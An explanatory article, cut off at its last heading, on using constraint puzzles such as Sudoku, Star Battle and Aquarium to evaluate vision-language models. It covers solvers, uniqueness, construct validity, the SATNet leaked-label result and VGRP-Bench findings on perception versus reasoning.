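# Constraint puzzles as tests of multimodal reasoning: why they are used and what they measure

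## What constraint puzzles are and why evaluators use them

To solve a constraint puzzle, the player fills in a grid so that it follows every rule on a stated list. In Sudoku, the best-known example, the player completes a partly filled 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Ordinary computer programs can finish a Sudoku in a fraction of a second. More recently, and especially since 2025, AI researchers have used constraint puzzles to test systems that handle pictures as well as text. Most of these systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A puzzle gives the model a board to read, rules to follow and a chain of consequences to work out, and the tester can check whether the final answer is right. It is harder to judge how much a right answer shows about the model's reasoning, which depends on details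 of how the puzzles work.

### The parts of a puzzle

*VGRP-Bench* (Ren, Tertikas and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 20 kinds of grid puzzle, breaks every puzzle into the same four parts. The variables are the cells that need a value, and the states are the values those cells hold at a given moment. The constraints are the rules, and the conditions are the digits or clues on the board at the start, which puzzle players usually call givens. For example, a 4×4 Sudoku has 16 variables, each with the possible values 1 to 4, and its constraints require every row, column and 2×2 box to hold four different digits. Without the rules, there would be 4<sup>16</sup> ways to fill the grid, about 4.3 billion. The rules reduce that number to 288, and the givens have to reduce it to one.

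Here is a 4×4 grid with four givens:

```
1 . | . .
. . | . 2
----+----
. 1 | . .
4 . | . .
```

Write r2c1 for the cell in row 2, column 1. Column 1 already holds 1 and 4, so r2c1 and r3c1 must share 2 and 3. Row 2 already has a 2, which makes r2c1 a 3 and r3c1 a 2. The lower-left box now holds 2, 1 and 4, so r4c2 is 3. Column 2 still lacks 2 and 4; row 2 has its 2, so the 4 goes in r2c2 and the 2 in r1c2. Row 2 now lacks only a 1, at r2c3. Row 4 lacks 1 and 2, and column 3 has just acquired its 1, so r4c3 is 2 and r4c4 is 1. That fills eight cells without a single guess, and then elimination runs out:

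```
1 2 | a b
3 4 | 1 2
----+----
2 1 | b a
4 3 | 2 1
```

The letters a and b stand for 3 and 4, in either order. Swapping them breaks no rule, because each row, column and box still contains both digits, so this puzzle has two solutions. A fifth given, r1c4 = 4, makes b 4 and a 3, so the only solution, read row by row, is 1234/3412/2143/4321.

Sudokus in books and newspapers always have exactly one solution, as Norvig (2006) notes in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*. Of the million random grids Norvig generated, many had several solutions and about 0.2% had none. An evaluator who generates puzzles by program therefore has to decide how to handle boards with several solutions, like the one with four givens. If the evaluator stores 1234/3412/2143/4321 as the answer and accepts only an exact match, a model that returns 1243/3412/2134/4321 scores zero even though its answer follows every rule.

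That is a real risk, since exact matching is the most common way to score language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used it. One remedy is to include only puzzles with a single solution. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, ran every puzzle through a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values satisfying a logical formula, to confirm that exactly one answer existed. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) describes a generator that uses exhaustive search to confirm that each of its picture-only logic grids has only one solution. Ren and colleagues did not enforce uniqueness, because doing so would have shrunk the pool of starting boards and slowed generation.

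When a puzzle has several valid answers, the grader has to check the response against the rules instead of comparing it with a stored grid. *GenPuzzle* (2026), a test for models that produce images, treats the reference picture in its open-ended tasks as one known solution among possible others. A rule check also has to confirm that the starting digits are still in place, or a model could return any of the 288 legal grids and pass. Ren and colleagues found that two Qwen2.5 models did something similar, producing possibly valid boards that ignored the starting digits.

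### Regions, and what one misread cell can do

A region puzzle is a constraint puzzle whose rules refer to outlined areas of the grid, or whose answer is a division of the grid into areas. The boxes in ordinary Sudoku are in the same place on every board, so players don't need to look for them. In a typical region puzzle, the outlines change from board to board, so a player who misreads one is solving a different puzzle.

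Star Battle, one of the 20 kinds in Ren and colleagues' set, shows this well. The player places stars so that each row, each column and each region contains exactly one, and no two stars touch, even diagonally. Take this 4×4 board, where the letters mark the regions:

```
A A A B
A C B B
C C D B
C D D D
```

Stars in neighbouring rows must be at least two columns apart. If the star in row 1 is in column 1, the star in row 2 must be in column 3 or 4, and both choices soon leave a row with no legal cell. Starting in column 4 fails by symmetry. Starting in column 2 forces columns 4, 1 and 3 in the rows below, and starting in column 3 forces 1, 4 and 2. Without considering the regions, this leaves only 2-4-1-3 and 3-1-4-2 out of the 24 ways to put one star in each row and column. The 3-1-4-2 placement puts two stars in region A (r1c3 and r2c1) and none in region C, so it fails. The 2-4-1-3 placement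 (r1c2, r2c4, r3c1, r4c3) puts one star in each of A, B, C and D, so it is the answer.

Suppose a model looking at a drawing of this board mistakes r3c1 for part of A. The correct placement then has two stars in A and none in C, and the 3-1-4-2 placement still fails, so no solution is left. Even if the model reasoned perfectly from there, it could only conclude that the puzzle is impossible.

If the model instead reads r3c4 as part of D, it still gets the right answer, though from the wrong board. If it reads r2c1 as part of C, both placements satisfy all the rules, so it may return the wrong one even if its deduction is flawless, and no contradiction will reveal the mistake. In *Reasoning or Pattern Matching?*, a survey of visual puzzle tests, Lymperaiou, Karampinis and colleagues (2026) report that across many benchmarks, small misreadings cascade through the later steps until the constraints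 no longer fit together.

Evaluators usually report the solve rate as their main result. This is the share of puzzles for which the whole final grid is correct, and it doesn't show whether a model failed because it misread an outline or because it made a wrong deduction. Some evaluators therefore also report perception accuracy, the share of boards that a model transcribes correctly from the picture.

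### How a solver works, and how hard Sudoku is

A solver is a conventional program that finds every answer to a constraint puzzle by elimination and search. Norvig's solver takes about a page of code, though as written it stops at the first answer. Its elimination step uses two rules. If a cell has only one possible value, the solver removes that value from every other cell in the same row, column and box. If a row, column or box has only one place left for a value, the solver puts the value there. Each change can trigger others, and these two rules alone are enough to finish an easy newspaper puzzle.

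Elimination alone stalls on harder grids. The first hard example in Norvig's essay has 17 givens; elimination fixes just three more cells and leaves 61 open, with about 4.6 × 10<sup>38</sup> combinations of the remaining candidates. The program then starts to search. It picks the open cell with the fewest candidates, tries one of them, and runs elimination again. If some cell ends up with no possible value, the guess was wrong, and the program returns to the position before the guess and tries the next candidate, a step called backtracking. Because every guess sets off a round of elimination, a single failure can rule out many combinations, and this grid needed only 25 tries.

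The star puzzle shows the same thing on a small scale. If the solver guesses that the star in row 1 is at r1c3, the only cell in row 2 that does not touch it is r2c1. But r2c1 lies in the same region, so the guess fails and the solver crosses out r1c3. In the Sudoku with four givens, by contrast, guessing a = 3 leads straight to a complete grid. A solver that stops there misses the other answer, so a solver checking for uniqueness has to go back and try a = 4.

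Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, studied the task of finding a different solution to a puzzle when one solution is already given. Puzzle designers face this problem when they check that no second grid fits the clues. Yato and Seta proved that for Sudoku (under its older name, Number Place) and two other puzzles, the task is as hard as any problem of its type. Their result implies that Sudoku itself is NP-complete.

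A problem belongs to the class NP if a program can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a problem is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method. The University of Oxford lecture page *NP-completeness of SUDOKU* outlines the proof that Sudoku is NP-complete. The proof starts with a partly filled n×n Latin square, a grid in which each of n numbers appears once per row and once per column. Filling in the blanks is an NP-complete problem. The proof copies each column of the square into the first column of one box in the top band of an n²×n² Sudoku, and fills all the other cells so that only the copied blanks stay open. Completing the Sudoku then completes the Latin square, so Sudoku is at least as hard.

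In this argument, a 4×4 Latin square needs a 16×16 Sudoku, and a 5×5 square needs a 25×25 one. The theorem concerns how the work increases as the grids get larger, so it has no bearing on any single 9×9 grid. Norvig's program solved 95 hard 9×9 puzzles in an average of 0.04 seconds each, and it solved in 0.01 seconds a grid that its maker had called the most difficult then known. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle Quickly*, an expanded version of the same essay, describes a longer program that solves 40,000 hard puzzles per second.

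The slowest of Norvig's million random grids took 188.79 seconds (it had several solutions, so it was not a proper Sudoku). Most of the difficulty came from an unlucky search order, since 27 out of 30 runs finished the same grid in under 0.02 seconds when Norvig shuffled the order in which the program tried digits.

Waugh draws a more cautious lesson from NP-completeness, that individual puzzles may allow shortcuts but surface-level pattern matching is unlikely to be enough across many kinds and sizes of puzzle. That seems a fair guess, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem is about worst cases, and published puzzles are ones that people can finish by hand.

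Ordinary Sudoku is easy for computers. Sakana AI (2025), the Japanese company behind a benchmark of unusual Sudokus, acknowledges this and says it is interested in whether AI can solve them in a human-like way. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) also notes that the puzzle is not difficult for symbolic methods. Evaluators want to find out whether a general-purpose model can solve it without a dedicated program. The test conditions matter a great deal, since a model that is allowed to write and run code can write a solver. Ren and colleagues state that none of the closed-source models in their comparison did so.

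### The case for puzzles

Evaluators make most use of the other half of NP, which is that a solution can be checked quickly. A program can grade a finished 9×9 Sudoku by checking the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the givens are unchanged. Sakana AI chose Sudoku partly because solutions are unique and each digit can be verified immediately. Waugh makes the same argument for pencil puzzles in general, and adds that a program can check the intermediate boards too. Many other tests lack this convenience. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of benchmarks relied at least partly on a language model to judge the answers, and 13.0% on human raters.

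Programs can also make the puzzles. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes Reasoning Gym, a library that pairs each reasoning task with a generator and a verifier. The generator takes settings for size and difficulty plus a random seed, and a new seed gives a new puzzle. The study drew 1,200 training puzzles and 96 test puzzles per difficulty level from the same generators. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a solver or verifier for every task. Generating new puzzles can help prevent contamination, which occurs when test puzzles or their solutions appear in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues recommend generated tasks for keeping benchmarks up to date.

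*ClassicLogic* (2026) reports that the standard way to generate a puzzle, removing clues one at a time from a solved grid, is often computationally intractable. Its generator avoids this by building reusable templates first. Some evaluators give up the unlimited supply that generators offer and use puzzles that a person designed with some idea in mind. Sakana AI obtained 100 handmade Sudokus from Nikoli, the publisher that gave the puzzle its name, on the grounds that handmade puzzles require more varied kinds of reasoning. Waugh collected puzzles from an online community whose members seldom post solutions.

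Evaluators mention adjustable difficulty more often than any other advantage of puzzles except grading. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses 21 grid puzzles at four difficulty levels each, says that puzzle benchmarks commonly emphasize verifiability and scalable difficulty. The simplest controls are the size of the puzzle and the number of clues. *TACIT Benchmark* varies its logic grids from 3 to 8 cells a side and from 4 to 20 constraints. Ren and colleagues reveal 25% to 75% of the cells in an easy Sudoku, 25% to 50% in a medium one and 15% to 40% in a hard one.

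These controls are crude. The three ranges in Ren and colleagues' scheme overlap, so a board with 30% of its cells filled could belong to any level. Difficulty can also depend on the search order, since Norvig's slow grid was hard for one order and trivial for most others. *ClassicLogic* tries to tie difficulty to reasoning more directly. It tests each puzzle against a solver limited to deduction strategies up to a chosen level of complexity. This shows which deductions the puzzle requires, which is closer to what a human player means by "hard". It still assumes that the model being tested finds the same deductions hard.

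Lymperaiou and colleagues instead put the most weight on how little outside knowledge puzzles need. They argue that popular tests with pictures mix reasoning with language fluency, world knowledge and dataset quirks, so a model can score well through shortcuts, and when it fails, nobody can tell why. They define a visual puzzle as an input, a set of rules and a space of candidate solutions, with no reliance on prior knowledge. They sort these puzzles into five families by the main kind of reasoning involved. Sudoku falls under deductive reasoning, where the rules are explicit and the conclusions necessarily follow from them.

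Sudoku, however, is an imperfect example of a puzzle that needs no prior knowledge. So much has been written about it that a model may have learned standard techniques, or whole solved grids, from its training text. This is one reason to use Sudoku variants, which add or change rules. Sakana AI contrasts them with chess and Go, where the rules never change and a system can learn the one game.

The last argument applies specifically to models that take images as input. A picture and a text can state the same problem. The star puzzle above can be fully described by its drawing or by four strings, AAAB, ACBB, CCDB and CDDD. If a model solves the puzzle from the strings but not from the drawing, it is probably misreading the drawing. Ren and colleagues supply a text version of every puzzle "to separate reasoning and perception", and *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in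 Sudoku* gives only one reason for choosing Sudoku, which is that it allows errors of perception and reasoning to be studied independently.

The separation is cleaner for some puzzles than for others. Ren and colleagues class Sudoku as easy to turn into text, and Thermometers, where the player fills drawn thermometers upward from the bulb, as hard. Text is also not a neutral baseline, because two cells that touch vertically sit far apart in a string of rows, and the model has to count positions to match them up. *Game2Real-Bench* avoids the comparison by putting only the task and the rules in its prompts and all the evidence about the particular puzzle in the image.

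### From solving puzzles to reasoning well

Evaluators use constraint puzzles mainly to judge how well a model reasons in general. They often move from "this model solves these puzzles" to "this model reasons well" in their opening paragraphs. Ren and colleagues call the structured reasoning that puzzles exercise "an essential skill for real-world problem-solving" and mention robot path planning and logistics scheduling. Lymperaiou and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing puzzles as "a pure logical reasoning evaluator". This description is hard to reconcile with their own finding that perception and reasoning are tightly entangled in current models, and with the effect of a single misread cell in the star puzzle.

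Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues define it for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. Reasoning ability is a construct, and a solve rate on Sudoku is at most an indicator of it.

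Bean and colleagues distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the task. For a visual Sudoku test, these might be multi-step deduction, completing the pictured grid, and the solve rate. A model that deduces well but misreads outlines will score too low for its deductive ability, and one that remembers the grid from its training data will score too high.

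Two kinds of evidence bear on whether the links hold, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* traces both to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability agree. Models that do well on Sudoku should also tend to do well on other tests of deduction, such as checking a proof or finding a contradiction in a contract. Discriminant validity means that the scores agree less closely with tests of other abilities. If Sudoku scores tracked a model's skill at copying tables out of images as closely as its skill at proofs, there would be little reason to call them a measure of reasoning.

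Many benchmarks lack this kind of evidence. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with any evidence of construct validity, and 18.5% of all those reviewed set out to measure reasoning. The review uses GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, as its worked example. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when the interpretation extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Treating Sudoku performance as a measure of general reasoning requires at least as large an inference.

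## SATNet and the visual Sudoku result that leaked labels explained

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) reported a neural network that learned to solve Sudokus from pictures using only examples, without the rules being programmed in. It also seemed to have learned what the handwritten digits meant. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning. A year later, another group found that the training set-up had given the network the correct digit for every picture.

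### What the layer computes

SATNet is a layer, a component of a larger neural network, that works as a logic solver. It represents a Sudoku as a set of true-or-false statements, one for each pairing of a cell and a digit, such as "r1c1 is 5". A 9×9 grid needs 81 × 9 = 729 of them. The rules become clauses, such as "r1c1 is not 5, or r1c2 is not 5". A SAT solver has to satisfy every clause, whereas SATNet solves an approximate version of MAXSAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy as many clauses as possible.

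Normally a programmer writes the clauses, but SATNet starts with a table of untrained numbers. The table has 600 rows for possible clauses and a column for each statement, plus columns for 300 spare variables that hold intermediate results. Each number represents how a statement counts for or against a clause, and training must adjust the numbers until the table behaves like the rules of Sudoku.

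Neural networks learn through small adjustments, but a value that can only be true or false can't change by a small amount. SATNet therefore replaces each statement with an arrow of length 1 in a space of several dozen dimensions, where one fixed arrow stands for "true". If the angle between a statement's arrow and the truth arrow is θ degrees, the statement is true with probability 1 − θ/180. This probability is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

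To solve a board, the layer fixes the arrows for the givens and starts the others in random directions. It then turns the free arrows one at a time, each to the direction that best fits the rest according to the table. This pushes apart the arrows for any two statements that should not both be true. When the arrows stop moving, the layer converts their angles back into probabilities.

During training, a loss function measures the error between these probabilities and the solved grid, and calculus gives the direction to adjust each number in the table to reduce it. The same calculation gives how to adjust the layer's inputs, so a network that supplies those inputs can learn at the same time.

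Wang and colleagues first trained SATNet on 9,000 puzzles written as symbols, and it solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. They then scrambled the input bits in the same way on every board, which destroys the layout of the grid but leaves the logic intact, and SATNet again solved 98.3%. This is good evidence that SATNet had learned the rules and not some feature of the layout.

### The picture version and its ceiling

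For the visual test, Wang and colleagues replaced each digit with a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and put a picture of a zero in each empty cell. LeNet, a small image classifier, turned each picture into digit probabilities. SATNet received those probabilities along with a mask marking which cells were given. The team trained LeNet and SATNet together on picture puzzles paired with their completed grids.

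The combined system solved 63.2% of the test boards, while a comparison network built only from image-processing layers solved almost none. Wang and colleagues concluded that their design could learn the rules of Sudoku "directly from pictorial inputs". If the finished grids were the only help, this was impressive, because the system would have had to work out both which pen strokes mean 7 and that no row holds two 7s.

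The SATNet paper compares the 63.2% with a theoretical best of 74.7%. If a classifier reads each digit correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it reads all n digits correctly with probability p<sup>n</sup>. LeNet is right on 99.2% of MNIST digits, and the test boards had 36.2 givens on average. Since 0.992<sup>36.2</sup> is about 0.747, even a perfect solver relying on LeNet's readings would solve only about three in four boards. SATNet reached 85% of that theoretical best.

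The same formula works for any board:

| Accuracy per cell | Chance of reading 36.2 givens correctly | Chance of reading all 81 cells correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16% | 2% |
| 99% | 70% | 44% |
| 99.2% | 75% | 52% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 92% |

The last column applies when a system must also recognise which cells are empty. *Sudoku Assistant* (Guns, Gamba and colleagues, 2023) describes a phone app that does this from a photograph, and uses the 44% figure to explain why a 99% accurate classifier is not good enough. Reading 95% of whole boards correctly would require about 99.94% accuracy per cell.

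The independence assumption suits the MNIST boards because Wang and colleagues' digits are separate pictures. It suits photographs less well because glare or a tilted camera tends to cause errors in several cells of the same board. The errors are then concentrated on fewer boards, so more boards are free of errors than the formula predicts.

### How the labels leaked

In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) found the flaw in Wang and colleagues' published code. The loss function compared the system's output with the finished grid in all 81 cells, including the givens, so the training labels included the correct digit for every picture.

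In the 4×4 puzzle from the previous section, whose solution is 1234/3412/2143/4321, the lower-left cell is a given. A visual version would show a handwritten 4 there, and the solution has a 4 in the same cell. If the classifier reads the picture as a 9, the SATNet layer passes the 9 through unchanged, because it never alters givens. The loss function then penalizes the error in that cell, and the correction goes straight back to the classifier, as in ordinary supervised training for digit recognition. With 9,000 training boards and 36.2 givens on each, the solutions supplied correct labels for roughly 326,000 digit pictures.

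The same code is harmless with symbolic puzzles. The givens are already correct digits in the input and stay unchanged in the output, so those cells add nothing to the error.

Chang and colleagues closed the leak by excluding the givens from the loss. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, which set the network's starting weights. The symbolic version scored 97.6% on the test boards with or without the change, but the visual version dropped to 0% on both test and training boards, so its problem went beyond generalising to new boards. Its classifier never identified digits better than chance.

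The visual result was fragile even with the leaked labels. Eight of the ten runs failed completely, and the average test score was 11.9%. The two successful runs reached 93.2% and 91.7% on the training boards, close to the 93.6% that Wang and colleagues had reported. In both runs, the solve rate stayed at zero for the first few passes through the data while the classifier learned the digits from the leaked labels, then began to rise.

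Chang and colleagues point out that anyone who has such labels can train a digit classifier first and then connect it to SATNet, which would be more reliable. The case for training both parts together depended on not needing the labels. The leak does not affect the symbolic result, which Chang and colleagues still count as progress.

### Learning the digits without labels

SATNet failed at a version of the symbol grounding problem, which is how a system connects symbols with the things it perceives. In visual Sudoku, the system must learn that a certain shape stands for the digit 7 without a label identifying it.

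The boards contain enough information to work out which digit each shape represents. Suppose the training labels cover only the digits that belong in the empty cells. A shape that often appears as a given, but never in a row where an empty cell should hold a 5, is probably the 5. But this inference uses the rule that a row can't repeat a digit, which the system is supposed to learn from the same boards.

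Chang and colleagues built a much easier test of grounding, in which the system is given one MNIST digit and must turn on the matching output out of ten. The classifier and SATNet must learn a shared code for the digits, but there is no puzzle to solve. In one straightforward configuration, SATNet averaged 19.9% accuracy and did no better than chance in nine runs out of ten. A plain network with no logic layer averaged 72.1%. The team raised SATNet's accuracy to 99.1% by making the classifier learn more slowly than the logic layer and changing its training method and output function. Even so, every model they tried failed at visual Sudoku without the leaked labels.

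In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) presented a fix that worked on Sudoku itself. They called a dataset "grounded" if its labels include the givens and "ungrounded" if its labels cover only the empty cells, so that no labels can leak. Their method first sorts the digit pictures into nine groups by appearance, without using labels. In successful runs, about 95% of the pictures landed in the right group, but this step does not identify which digit each group represents.

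The next step relies on the fact that Sudoku's rules don't change if every 3 is swapped with every 8, so SATNet can learn them from arbitrary group numbers. During this training, the method uses a special loss function to search for the renaming that best matches the group numbers to the digits in the solved cells. Once the renaming is clear, the method keeps it fixed and trains the whole system in the usual way.

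This raised the solve rate on ungrounded boards from 0% to 64.8%. Topan and colleagues also traced the random failures to a programming bug and to the way the code returned its predictions for the givens. With both corrected, the original system solved 66.5% of boards when it had the leaked labels. The repair needs a sorting step that is at least 88% accurate, and four of ten runs were below that. The sorting step also needs the number of different digits as an input.

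The two solve rates are nearly the same, 66.5% with a label for every given and 64.8% with none, so the share of correct final grids alone does not show which system learned its digits from labels. To find out, an evaluator has to know exactly what the training data contained, or remove the suspected labels and see whether the score drops, as Chang and colleagues did.

Topan and colleagues also scored the parts separately, and their results show that most of the remaining failures came from misreading the givens. The original system read 99.0% of the givens correctly, and its logic layer solved 96.6% of boards supplied as symbols. Multiplying 0.990<sup>36.2</sup> by 0.966 gives about 67%, almost exactly the observed solve rate. The same calculation for the repaired system, which read 98.9% of givens correctly, gives about 65%.

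### Giving the solver the rules

Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020) doubted that a system should have to learn the rules of Sudoku. In *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving*, they argued that the rules are easy to write down and that reading the pictures is the hard part. They trained a classifier openly on labelled digits, programmed the rules into a conventional solver, and tested the two together on 3,000 of the SATNet boards.

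In their simplest version, the solver takes the classifier's best guess for each given. The classifier identified 94.75% of digits correctly, and the system solved 14.67% of boards, close to the 14.2% that the formula predicts. The solver found no solution for 84.43% of boards and returned a wrong grid for under 1%. So on these boards a misread digit nearly always produced a contradiction, unlike the misread region in the star puzzle, which allowed a wrong answer to be accepted.

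Their better version uses contradictions to correct misread digits. The solver receives the classifier's full probabilities for each picture and looks for the legal grid with the highest joint probability. Suppose the classifier gives one cell in a row a 0.99 probability of being a 1 and 0.01 of being a 7, and gives another cell 0.6 for a 1 and 0.4 for a 7. Choosing the most likely digit for each cell would put two 1s in the row. Of the legal alternatives, 1 and 7 has a joint probability of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and 7 and 1 has 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, so the solver corrects the second cell to a 7.

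With the same classifier, this raised the solve rate from 14.67% to 92.33%. Also rejecting any reading whose givens allowed a second solution raised it to 92.93%. With a stronger classifier that read 99.384% of digits correctly, the two techniques together raised the solve rate from 80.1% to 99.6%.

These results also show that Wang and colleagues' 74.7% was not a true upper limit, because it assumes that one misread digit always prevents a correct solution. Topan and colleagues had already raised this objection, though they found that SATNet could rarely recover from such an error. When they changed one given on a symbolic board, SATNet reached the right solution 3.2% of the time if the altered board was still solvable, and never if it wasn't. The 74.7% was therefore a reasonable estimate of SATNet's limit, but a solver that works with probabilities can far exceed it.

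A high solve rate can therefore hide weak reading as well as weak reasoning. Mulamba and colleagues' first classifier read only about one board in seven well enough to give a correct solution by itself, and the rules built into the solver made up nearly all the difference. When the solver accepts only the classifier's best guesses, however, the solve rate measures only digit recognition. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2020) note in their paper on NeurASP, a system that joins neural networks to a logic-programming language, that the rate then equals the share of boards read without error.

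Later researchers have made the digits harder to read and scored digit recognition separately. Guns and colleagues moved to phone photographs partly because recent classifiers are nearly perfect on MNIST, whereas photographs add grid lines, odd angles and poor lighting. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) returns to ungrounded boards and reports three numbers: the classifier's accuracy on single digits, the share of grids filled correctly when the solver must accept the classifier's readings, and the share when the solver may correct them. The classifier was about one percentage point less accurate than its competitors, which left many grids wrong under the second measure. But the system had learned the rules correctly, so the solver could fix misreadings that broke a rule. A reader given only one of the three numbers could have judged the system weak or strong, depending on which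 number it was.

Perception and reasoning are harder to separate in a vision-language model, where one network both reads the board and fills it in. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proposed complete grids for 200 pictured puzzles. It solved 45 when told only whether its answers were valid, and 73 when a MaxSAT solver also pointed out which digits to reconsider. The solver can identify conflicting digits, but not whether the model misread a given or made a bad deduction. Evaluators can partly distinguish these errors by checking the given cells in the model's answer separately from the cells it had to fill. Having the model transcribe the board or solve a text version of the puzzle is a more direct check.

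## VGRP-Bench and the same puzzle as picture and text

Ren and colleagues built both of these checks into VGRP-Bench, released in March 2025. They had each model copy out the board as well as solve the puzzle, and they prepared a text version of every puzzle. If a model copies badly or does much better with text, poor perception may explain its errors. Whether the results support that explanation depends on what the copying task covers and on what else changes when a picture becomes text.

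### What VGRP-Bench measures

The 20 puzzle types have up to three difficulty levels, and the harder levels have larger grids and longer solutions. An easy Sudoku has a 4×4 grid. Ordinary Sudoku has no hard level because the next size after 9×9 is 16×16, which Ren and colleagues considered too large. They tested 16 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several versions of Google's Gemini, and open models from the Qwen, Llama and LLaVA families. Two were reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QVQ-72B, which write out their reasoning at length before answering.

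Each condition consisted of five runs of 20 puzzles, or 100 answers. The standard error is therefore about 5 percentage points for a solve rate near 50%, and about 7 points for the difference between two such rates. A gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

In the main test, the model receives a picture and the rules. In a single response, it returns the current board as a grid of symbols, its step-by-step reasoning, and the solution. VGRP-Bench calculates perception accuracy from the first grid and the solve rate from the solution. Ren and colleagues also asked short questions about single cells. The model had to name a cell's contents, choosing for example from 1, 2, 3, 4 and empty, or judge whether a particular digit could legally go in a particular cell.

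The questions about legal moves test only whether a move immediately breaks a rule. In the 4×4 Sudoku with four givens from the first section, a 3 at r1c2 repeats nothing in its row, column or box, so the right response is "valid", even though the cell has to hold a 2. A model could answer every such question correctly without being able to solve a puzzle. With only two possible responses, guessing would also get about half of a balanced set right.

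The copying task has a less obvious limit, which shows up in region puzzles. In Aquarium, the outlined regions are tanks, and the numbers at the side give how many cells in each row and column hold water. Water lies level, so if one cell of a tank is wet, every cell of that tank in the same row or below is wet too. Here is a small example with three tanks:

```
A A B | 0
A C B | 2
C C B | 3
------+
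2 1 2
```

Row 1 is dry and row 3 is full. Column 2 has only one wet cell, which must be r3c2, so r2c2 is dry. The two wet cells in row 2 are therefore r2c1 and r2c3.

The Aquarium prompt requires the current state of the grid, with an asterisk for each unknown cell. For this board, the correct transcription is nine asterisks, without the outlines or the totals. Suppose a model takes r2c1 to be part of tank C. Then r2c1 and r2c2 must be both wet or both dry. Row 2 needs two wet cells, so both must be wet, but that puts two wet cells in column 2, so the misread puzzle has no solution. The model gets full marks for perception but fails to solve the puzzle, and anyone comparing the two scores would blame its reasoning for an error in perception.

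The prompts for Star Battle and for Jigsaw Sudoku, which has irregular regions instead of square boxes, also leave out the region outlines. In Killer Sudoku, the numbers in each group of cells, called a cage, must add up to a printed total, and the prompt excludes those totals from the model's transcription. VGRP-Bench's perception accuracy is therefore most informative for ordinary Sudoku, where the givens are nearly all the model has to read, and can miss the most important errors in region puzzles.

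Many of the models, especially the small open ones, returned badly formatted answers, so Ren and colleagues ran a program that fixes broken syntax and had GPT-4o rewrite responses in a standard form. A script in their released code then scores the result. They do not specify in the paper whether this script checks the answer against the puzzle's rules or compares it with a stored solution. The difference matters because their generator allows puzzles with several solutions, like the 4×4 Sudoku with four givens, and comparing answers with a single stored solution would mark some correct ones wrong.

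### Results from early 2025

Every model stayed below an 80% solve rate on the easy puzzles. Apart from Claude, most of the closed models transcribed fewer than half of the easy boards correctly. Transcription was best for Hitori, where every cell starts with a number and the player shades some cells. It also improved on Sudoku boards with more starting digits. Ren and colleagues think this suggests that the models recognise digits but have trouble finding the gridlines, which they need to place a digit when its neighbours are blank.

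Their examples of errors fit this explanation. In a typical one, the model reads a 2 in the second cell of a row as being in the third. If a model misreads the 2 in r2c4 of the 4×4 Sudoku as being in r2c3, the same deductions as before lead to 1234/3421/2143/4312, among other grids. This grid is a legal Sudoku and matches the givens as the model read them, but it has a 1 in r2c4, where the real board has a 2. In the SATNet test boards, which had about 36 givens, a misread digit nearly always caused a contradiction, but on a sparse board it may not cause one.

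Shifts may also affect several cells at once. *Seeing Without Understanding*, a 2026 study of vision-language models playing board games such as chess, found that when models misread a board, they tend to misplace neighbouring pieces in the same direction. The whole-board formula in the previous section assumes that mistakes are independent. These mistakes aren't, so accuracy on single cells is a poor guide to how many boards a model reads perfectly.

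Models also misread what symbols mean. In Killer Sudoku, they often mistook a cage total for a digit in a cell, even though the totals are smaller and red. In Thermometers, they sometimes reported empty cells as filled. Some models copied the whole board correctly but gave a wrong answer when asked about a single cell, so the two perception tests don't always give the same result. Sometimes a model replied that it couldn't view images at all, which is little evidence of how well it would have read the board.

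Models mostly failed at the higher difficulty levels. When puzzles were given as pictures, no model solved more than 10% of the medium-level puzzles in any of the 20 types. On medium Thermometers, every model transcribed fewer than 5% of boards correctly and solved none.

Models solved substantially more of the easy puzzles as text than as pictures, but GPT-4o still solved fewer than 30% of 4×4 Sudokus as text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on most of the easy text puzzles, though Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did better on a few, including the sum puzzles Kakuro and Kakurasu. Nearly all text scores were close to zero at the medium level, and all were zero at the hard level.

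The written reasoning gives some idea of why, and the failures it shows are unrelated to vision. Models tended to fill cells in reading order, even when other cells had only one possible value. They also failed to account for digits they had already placed. Working from text, GPT-4o-mini gave 2142 as the last row of a Sudoku and didn't correct the repeated 2. QVQ-72B often kept reasoning until it reached its output limit.

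### What the gap between picture and text can show

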